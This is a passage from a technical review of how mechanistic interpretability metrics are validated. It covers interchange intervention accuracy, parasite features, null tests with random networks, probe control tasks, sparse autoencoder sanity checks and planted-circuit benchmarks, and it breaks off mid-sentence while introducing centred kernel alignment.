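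Exclusive-or can illustrate how the proof constructs such a map. With the four inputs numbered 1 to 4 in the order of the table, the map rewrites the activations for input 3 (a = 1, b = 0) as the list (3, 3), those for input 2 (a = 0, b = 1) as (2, 2), and so on. Replacing the first entry for input 3 with the one from input 2 gives (2, 3). No ordinary input produces this list, so the researcher can choose which activations it turns into when the map is reversed. They choose activations that make the network output 0 to match the two-case program, or 1 to match the exclusion program. Both programs get a perfect score because the map determines which answer the network outputs.

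Input-injectivity matters because an algorithm can be ruled out when a layer loses information about the input. If a layer held only "a or b" and "a and b", its activations would be the same for inputs 2 and 3, so no map could recover "a and not b" from that layer. The two-case program would therefore fail the test there.

Real networks seem to satisfy the injectivity assumption. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective, ignoring computer rounding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that trained language models are injective too. However, two inputs may produce activations that differ only in the tenth decimal place. That difference satisfies the theorem, but any map that a researcher could train might be unable to use it.

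### High scores on random networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it does not guarantee that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with several layers.

One task was *hierarchical equality*. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to determine whether both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With rotations, its IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two results are no longer available there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. The same algorithm reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in untrained networks with random weights.

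One algorithm's IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. The map seems to have been too small to store so much detail, since it could reach over 99 per cent on 1,000 training examples but no more than 55 per cent on 1.28 million. Practical limits on the map therefore rule out some algorithms, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to the network.

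The other main task was *indirect object identification*, in which a language model completes a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learn the task. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect for untrained models of every size.

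Random models can't do the task, so they fail the theorem's last assumption, but the construction still suggests why they score well. An exchange between two different inputs usually creates a list that no ordinary input produces. The choice of map then determines the output, so the network's own ability matters only when nothing is exchanged.

The language-model result depended on testing the map with the same names used to train it. When the researchers tested the map on new names, it failed on the random 410-million-parameter model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Testing on new names therefore separated a model that could do the task from one that couldn't.

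It is harder to separate two algorithms in networks that can all do the task. For this, Sutter and colleagues used a logical function that has two equivalent forms:

(p and q) or (q and r) = q and (p or r).

They trained some networks to hold the intermediate values of the left-hand form in their second layer, and others to hold those of the right-hand form. They then measured the IIA of both.

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA of that form | IIA of the other form |
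|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand form | Rotation | about 100% | about 75% |
| Right-hand form | Rotation | about 100% | about 65% |
| Either form | Non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both cases, but non-linear maps could not. The test inputs were new random vectors, so success on new inputs of the same kind is not enough to show that a map has found the network's own algorithm.

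### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The theorem relies on very flexible maps, but the problem also arises without them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found that 85 circuits computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or". A labelling was valid if each neuron's activations could be divided into 0s and 1s that agreed with its gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid labellings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

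They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

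Some of these explanations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of one circuit, but these use only six different ways of dividing the neurons' activations into 0s and 1s. The labellings otherwise differ only in what their gates would output for combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, one neuron receives "not both" and "neither" from the layer below. Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so a gate that computes "not both" OR "neither" always gives the same result as one that copies "not both". Méloux and colleagues count these as different labellings. A researcher could distinguish them by forcing "neither" to be true and "not both" to be false, but the labelling test doesn't include interventions.

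Different placements of one algorithm also matter less when sorting networks into mechanism classes, because the network would be in the same class wherever the algorithm was located. It is more damaging that two algorithms both scored perfectly in one network. But when Méloux and colleagues used IIA to test 56 formulas for exclusive-or in another network, only four passed. They also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to four. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so richer tasks may allow fewer rival explanations, though the handwriting example suggests that they still allow some.

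### Restricting the map to linear functions

One reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which did identify the right algorithm in the networks trained on the two logical forms. This restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it, and the network's real algorithm will get a low score.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly non-linear representations, but that nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a variable non-linearly and used it causally. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that language models encode some concepts non-linearly. They also found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes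 higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Linear maps can also give high scores to algorithms that a network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call the cause a *parasite feature*, a false link between one direction in the activations that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. Suppose a language model has a number u that is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but never uses u to choose a verb. Instead, it picks "is" if another number, v, is negative and "are" if v is positive. Both subjects are singular, so v is −1 for both.

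A linear map can rewrite (u, v) as (u, v − 2u). The sentence about the man becomes (−1, 1). Replacing the first entry with the woman's gives (1, 1), and reversing the map gives v = 1 + 2 = 3. The model now outputs "are", as if it followed a rule that women take plural verbs, but the map created this rule by tying v to u.

The paper proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever a network has two such directions and the inputs are clustered tightly enough. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In experiments, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions made gender control the verb in the model Pythia-1b.

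The same kind of map seemed to find a more plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry, so putting its carry value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The map produced this change, but ablating the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Ablating two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need those two dimensions to add, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may have compensated for their loss.

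The researchers also plotted what the model outputs at each point in the two dimensions. For a real feature, subject-verb number agreement, ordinary sentences lay in the region that produces their own verb form. For the parasite features, ordinary inputs lay in a region where moving them did not change the output, and the regions that did change it lay in an unrelated direction. IIA does not detect this difference, so the plot is a useful check alongside it.

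### Weighing accuracy against complexity

Another reply is to allow any map but report how complex it has to be. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA for the 410-million-parameter model throughout its training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end. Simpler maps therefore became sufficient as the model learned the task.

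This approach assumes that a network's real algorithm needs a simpler map than its rivals do. It also requires a measure of complexity and a rule for how much a simpler map should offset a lower score. If one algorithm scores 95 per cent with a linear map and another scores 100 per cent with a two-layer map, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine which is the better explanation. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never resolved it.

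Sparsity is a similar criterion for circuits, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. They doubt that one extra neuron is reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest instead requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. This assumes that the rival explanations will eventually fail one of them.

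### Accepting several descriptions

It may also be reasonable to accept more than one explanation. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view in which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network.

Some pairs of descriptions are compatible because they differ in level of detail, as with the abstract algorithm that Clock and Pizza networks may share. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such pairs by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

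The pragmatic view assumes that the purpose doesn't require choosing between the explanations. Someone who only wants to steer a model's output often doesn't need to choose, but someone sorting networks into mechanism classes does. If both programs for exclusive-or fit a network equally well, a score based on that fit cannot determine which class the network belongs to. The researcher has to find a test on which the programs differ, or treat them as one class.

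### How often papers state their assumptions

Each of these replies depends on an assumption that a reader would need to know. *Position*, published in May 2026, audits ten interpretability papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation metric, such as IIA or circuit faithfulness, instead of stating those assumptions. The other two were mainly critiques of existing methods.

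One person chose and coded the ten papers, so this sample can't show how common the problem is in the field. The audit also had two people code 30 papers, and again neither found a section on assumptions. But they read only the abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, where such a section would not appear. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The result for the ten papers is better evidence because the coder searched their main text.

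*Position* recommends that authors list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption were false. For a study that uses IIA, the most important assumption is which maps it allows. The study could test this assumption by reporting the IIA of a rival algorithm with the same maps. This test would have exposed the problem in the networks trained on the two logical forms.

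## Tests on networks that lack the mechanism

A metric for detecting a mechanism should give a low score to a network that doesn't have it. Researchers can test this on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and takes almost no time to make. Such a network can serve as a negative control, just as a program that calculates its answers does for a table detector. Interchange intervention accuracy failed this kind of test when Sutter and colleagues got scores of over 80 per cent from untrained networks.

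Suppose a probe uses the activations of a network trained to add numbers to predict whether a sum needs a carry, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. The network may have learned to compute carries, or the probe may be computing them itself from information about the inputs in the activations. If the same kind of probe is right 88 per cent of the time on an untrained copy of the network, training has raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

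### Choosing what to randomise

An untrained copy of the network is only one possible *null*, a comparison case that lacks the mechanism. If the score drops when a researcher randomises one part of the experiment, the drop rules out one alternative explanation for the original score.

| Randomised part | Explanation that a drop in the score rules out |
|---|---|
| All weights, as at the start of training | The architecture and inputs produce the score without any learning |
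| All weights, keeping their overall size | The score only reflects how large trained weights are |
| Inputs, replaced with noise | The measuring method gives high scores to anything |
| Labels used to train the network | Any trained network would score as high, whatever it had learned |
| Labels used to train the probe | The probe learned the task by itself |

The second row matters because training often changes the size of the weights, and a metric could respond to that alone. One remedy is to shuffle a layer's trained weights, which keeps their values and changes only their arrangement. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists this option alongside drawing new weights.

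A single random network may also be unusual. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, proposes a formal hypothesis test against randomised networks. For example, a researcher could score 99 random networks along with the trained one. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. For probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects.

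The same metric can pass this test on one architecture and fail it on another. Gradient symmetricity, for example, is always 1 for MLP-Add, so even an untrained network of that design, which can't do modular addition, gets a perfect score for the Pizza algorithm.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

A *saliency map* is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several ways of making these maps on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random values, one block at a time, starting at the output. Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the answer, changed as expected. Maps made by Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same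 even when every weight was random.

These maps still looked sensible because they traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which involves no neural network, produces very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even one layer of random image filters can have this effect, because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at an edge. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that the methods that leave gradients unmodified were all sensitive to random weights.

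In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they matched those labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images, which they could do only by memorising them. If a map looks the same for such a network as for the original, it can't explain what the original learned about the relationship between images and labels.

Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated Gradients roughly multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in its maps whatever the weights are. Its maps stayed similar to the originals when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, but when they included the sign, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

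### Random labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to find out how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

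*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one at predicting real parts of speech, but 21.6 points better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its high part-of-speech accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

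Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two of ELMo's layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

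A control task tests the probe, so it can't show whether the network learned the information in training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes that predicted chemical properties from the activations of a network trained to generate molecules. The probes predicted these properties almost as well from the activations of an untrained network. Training improved the score by at most 0.036, and by 0.005 for drug-likeness. The probes mostly relied on how the researchers had encoded the atoms and their bonds.

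### In-context learning as gradient descent

Researchers can also use an untrained network to test a claim about a specific mechanism. *In-context learning* is a language model's ability to get better at a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Dai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model in effect performs *gradient descent*, the procedure that trains neural networks, using the examples as training data. They measured how each attention layer's output changed when they put the examples in the prompt, and how it changed when they trained the model on the examples. The two changes pointed in more similar directions than random vectors did.

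Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with an untrained model of the same design. Untrained models can't learn in context, so any similarity must have another cause. On five text classification datasets, the average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. A second score, for changes in attention, averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, but about three quarters of that gap came from one dataset.

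Random vectors were too weak a baseline because two unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But in this experiment both changes came from running the same examples through the same architecture, which can make them similar without any learned mechanism.

The original score had another flaw. Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length 1 before calculating the changes, which can make unrelated changes look alike. Suppose the output without examples is a vector z of length 1. The prompt adds a vector r and the training adds a vector s, both of length √3 and perpendicular to z and to each other. The new outputs, z + r and z + s, have length 2, so after scaling, the changes are

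(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + s)/2 − z = (s − z)/2.

Both contain −z/2, which gives them a cosine of 1/4 even though r and s have nothing in common.

Deutch and colleagues describe the untrained models' scores as strong evidence against the gradient descent hypothesis. The scores are better evidence against the metric, since a trained model could perform gradient descent even if the metric couldn't detect it. A more direct argument against the hypothesis is that in-context learning and gradient descent use different information. Examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through earlier layers, whereas gradient descent also uses information from later layers to change a layer's weights. A version of gradient descent without this difference raised the average cosine from 0.10 to 0.17 on six datasets, which is still low.

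None of this counts against the narrower claim that small transformers trained on regression problems may perform gradient descent on a simple linear function, which is very different from a network retraining itself.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The largest test of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders. Each direction in an autoencoder's dictionary has a *latent*, a number that measures how strongly the direction is present. Researchers often grade latents automatically, using a language model that reads passages in which a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "words about economic development". The model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the latent. If it usually judges correctly, the latent gets a high explanation score.

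Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Initial:** the same model before any training.
- **Re-randomised:** random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
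- **Re-randomised except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, with a new random vector in place of a word's embedding every time the word appears.

In the largest model, the explanation scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The grading method therefore gives high scores to models that have learned nothing, though not to noise. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The re-randomised versions were closer to the trained model than the initial version was, probably because they kept the size of the weights. Using only the initial weights would have made the metrics look better than they are.

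The latents themselves differed. One latent in a re-randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share little except the word. A latent in the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with *token entropy*, which shows how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens (words or parts of words). A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to stay low.

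Entropy was also high in the noise control, where latents were active on many tokens for no discernible reason, so entropy alone does not measure abstraction. The trained model differed in having some latents with both high entropy and high explanation scores. Averaging explanation scores over all latents hides these latents.

Two earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their explanation scores. This fits the Pythia results, in which random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

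Heap and colleagues suggest that chess and language differ in their raw data. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful, so the text given to even a random network already breaks up into sparse, nameable pieces. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that a metric validated on chess models will work on language models.

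### Real structure in random networks

One could object that the autoencoders were right about the random transformers. If an input is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, we can write it as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

A random layer changes the directions but keeps z the same, so an autoencoder that recovers z from that layer has found something real. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, small random networks even made word vectors easier to describe with a few directions. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained image networks also have useful structure, which researchers have used to remove noise from pictures.

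Whether a random network is a fair negative control depends on what the explanation score is meant to measure. A random transformer may correctly score high if the score only measures whether activations contain sparse, nameable directions. But papers that use autoencoders to explain how a model works usually need a high score to mean that the model *learned* to compute those directions. Under that meaning, a random transformer should score low, and the explanation score fails the test.

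A random model's failure at a task is good evidence that it lacks a mechanism for the whole task, but it may still have some of the parts. A random transformer can't predict text, but it preserves information about which word it received, and a metric that detects only this information will give it a high score.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's *encoder* determines when each latent is active, and its *decoder* holds the direction each latent stands for. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

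According to the paper's summary, these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The probing test measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as a review's sentiment. The editing test measures whether one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

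However, these figures come from different baselines. The table shows the main results for one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. Saying that the baselines match them is therefore too strong, although the gaps in probing are surprisingly small for autoencoders with random parts.

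The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.02. Both versions that restrict the decoder still train the encoder fully, and the interpretability and probing tests depend only on when latents are active, so the frozen encoder is the stricter null for those tests. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

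The editing score should be compared with about 0.5, which is what an edit that did nothing would score, because the metric averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. On Llama, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

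Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger case against explained variance with synthetic data. They generated each activation by adding about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200, using some directions much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

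The autoencoders mainly found the most common directions. In this data, the most common 8 per cent of directions account for about 55 per cent of all activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing most directions. TopK's advantage may be specific to the synthetic data, since its frozen versions were again competitive on real activations.

### Comparing latents with human labels

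In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested several metrics on autoencoders for image models. They used photographs of birds, labelled with attributes such as breast pattern, and of everyday scenes, labelled with the objects in them. They compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations.

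Two of the metrics were their own. *MATCHScore* finds the latents that best match each human label, usually up to three per label, and measures how well those latents agree with the label. *TAPAScore* uses pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and a copy edited to make the breast spotted, and checks whether the matched latents switch on or off accordingly.

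| Metric | Result without training |
|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Close to zero |
| FMS (how well single latents predict a concept) | Lower for everyday scenes, little change for birds |
| MS (similarity of the images that activate a latent) | Little change |
| CKNNA (whether similar images stay close together) | Higher for the untrained autoencoder, lower for random activations |

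Only MATCHScore and TAPAScore passed on both sets of images. The comparison is a little unfair to MS and FMS because Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole autoencoders, though they were designed for individual latents. CKNNA may correctly measure what it was designed to measure, since random projections often preserve which points are close together, but it doesn't measure whether latents match human concepts.

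MATCHScore also needed a correction, because an untrained autoencoder's score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. A larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match. Before comparing dictionaries, the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. That score estimates how much of the trained autoencoder's score is due to chance, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

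### Telling trained networks apart

The two metrics that passed often rank trained autoencoders differently. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, MATCHScore rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores across autoencoders was near zero when MATCHScore could use several latents per label, and negative when it could use only one.

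A null test compares a trained system with an untrained one. Training changes many things at once, so a metric can pass without detecting a particular mechanism. Accuracy in modular addition would pass easily, yet it can't distinguish networks that use the Clock algorithm from those that use the Pizza algorithm.

Failing a null test doesn't prove that a metric is useless for this purpose either. Consider two hypothetical metrics:

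| | Untrained | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First metric | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second metric | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first metric passes the null test but can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The second can't detect mechanism A, because an untrained network gets the same score, but it separates A from B perfectly. A researcher could still use it on networks known to have learned the task by one of these two mechanisms.

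Randomising weights can't produce equally accurate networks with different mechanisms, so researchers have to build each mechanism into a network or train a network to use it.

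## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can write a known algorithm into a network. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights without any training. Researchers can then run a probe or a circuit search on the transformer and check the findings against the program.

Compiled networks differ from trained ones, though. The programs can express only part of what transformers do, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers that learned by ordinary training to follow the circuits of compiled programs, and one that learned a simplified version of a circuit for indirect object identification. The designers assigned each step of a program to particular attention heads or layers of neurons. During training, they performed interchange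 interventions on those components and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's. They also penalised the network when components outside the circuit affected its output.

The proof by Sutter and colleagues is less of a concern here because it assumes the researcher can choose a flexible alignment map after training. InterpBench's designers fix the alignment before training, so a high score is much better evidence.

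### Crossing mechanism with width

Suppose a researcher plants mechanism X in some narrow and some wide networks, does the same with mechanism Y, and ensures that all the networks are equally accurate. The table shows the networks' average scores on three hypothetical metrics.

| | Mechanism | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | X | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Y | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Metric B | X | 0.8 | 0.3 |
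| | Y | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Metric C | X | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| | Y | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Metric A tracks the mechanism and metric B tracks the width. A researcher who had only narrow X networks and wide Y networks would get 0.8 and 0.3 from both metrics, and could not tell which metric tracked the mechanism.

Changing the mechanism moves metric C's score by 0.2, and changing the width moves it by 0.3. X networks score higher than Y networks of the same width, but a wide X network (0.5) scores below a narrow Y network (0.6), so no single cut-off separates X from Y. The stopwatch had the same problem with programs run on different computers. Metric C is still usable for comparing networks of equal width.

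The effect of mechanism on a metric can also reverse with network width. If mechanism X scored 0.8 in narrow networks and 0.3 in wide ones, and mechanism Y scored 0.3 in narrow networks and 0.8 in wide ones, both would average 0.55. The averages would show no difference between the mechanisms, even though the metric separates them at each width.

The researcher has to plant both mechanisms by the same method. If X came from a compiler and Y from training, a difference in scores might only reflect which networks had been trained. The researcher also needs several networks in each group to measure how much the scores vary within it.

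### Choosing between circuits of equal size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests circuit faithfulness, a metric researchers commonly use to choose between proposed circuits. The tests use ten of the InterpBench networks and four language-model tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out.

A larger circuit keeps more of the network, so it tends to preserve more behaviour whether or not it is the right one. Geng and colleagues therefore compared only circuits of the same size. They made the altered circuits by replacing components of the known circuit with an equal number from outside it, from a single component up to 75 per cent of the circuit.

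They gave each circuit two scores. Its faithfulness, F, was how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's on 100 prompts. Its held-out behaviour, Q, was usually the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full network's. They call a pair of circuits *misranked* if the better one, B, and the worse one, W, satisfy

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(B) < F(W).

Geng and colleagues ablated the signals from outside each circuit in three ways, replacing them with values from another prompt (*resampling*), with means or with zeros. The table shows how often they found pairs of edited circuits misranked. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 must complete a span of years with a year later than the first.

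| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on the Greater-Than task, choosing the more faithful circuit is slightly worse than choosing at random. When the choice is wrong, the chosen circuit gives a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the other.

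Faithfulness scores can also fail on a positive control. Geng and colleagues compared the planted circuit in one InterpBench network with edited versions of it. With zero ablation, the score misranked the two circuits in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and the average gap in behaviour was 61 points. The planted circuit reproduced 99.89 per cent of the network's answers, so no edited circuit could beat it by more than 0.11 points. Most of the errors must therefore have come from scoring a damaged circuit above the planted one. In another network, the score never ranked an edited circuit above the planted one, but with zero ablation it still misranked 18.2 per cent of comparisons between edited circuits, so passing the positive control did not make it reliable for choosing among alternatives.

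The comparison between resampling and zeros is not quite fair, because Geng and colleagues measured held-out behaviour with resampling throughout. Faithfulness under resampling therefore shares a method with the measure it is compared against, and Campbell and Fiske would expect closer agreement for that reason alone. Some of the rise from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent may come from this shared method. Resampling does seem to be a reasonable standard, though, since the planted circuits reproduced at least 97 per cent of the networks' answers under it.

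Geng and colleagues then ran four automatic search methods on the same tasks. In the four language-model tasks, with resampling, they found that 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of the pairs of discovered circuits were misranked, depending on the search method. A wrong choice lost only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average, or one or two prompts in a hundred, and another set of 100 prompts would probably reverse the order of some of these pairs. But chance can't explain the losses of 25 points under zeros.

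They attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*, in which the replaced signals give components inside the circuit inputs that might never occur in the full network. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and held-out prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring roughly 5 per cent of the groups of signals was enough.

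This is good evidence that rankings depend on the context, but the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and needed only one to succeed. Running the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoring signals tends to correct rankings or can reverse almost any of them. Geng and colleagues also warn that a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not compute itself.

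"Better" in this study means better held-out behaviour, which is not the same as being closer to the real mechanism. On InterpBench, the search method EAP-IG found circuits that reproduced the network's answers more often, on average, than the planted circuit did in nine of the ten networks, and equally often in the tenth. In those nine networks, EAP-IG's circuits therefore count as better than the planted one. Geng and colleagues accept that they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism. A more direct test would check whether faithfulness rises with the share of the planted circuit that a candidate contains.

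### Comparing activations

Other scores compare the activations of two whole networks, without identifying a circuit in either. In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the researcher shows both networks the same inputs and, for each network, measures the distance between its activations for every pair of inputs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if, for example, both networks respond to dogs much as they do to cats and very differently to lorries. Because RSA compares only distances, the networks can have different numbers of neurons. Neuroscientists also use it to compare networks with brains.

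*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) works in a similar way. Let X and Y contain the activations of the two networks, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's mean. Then

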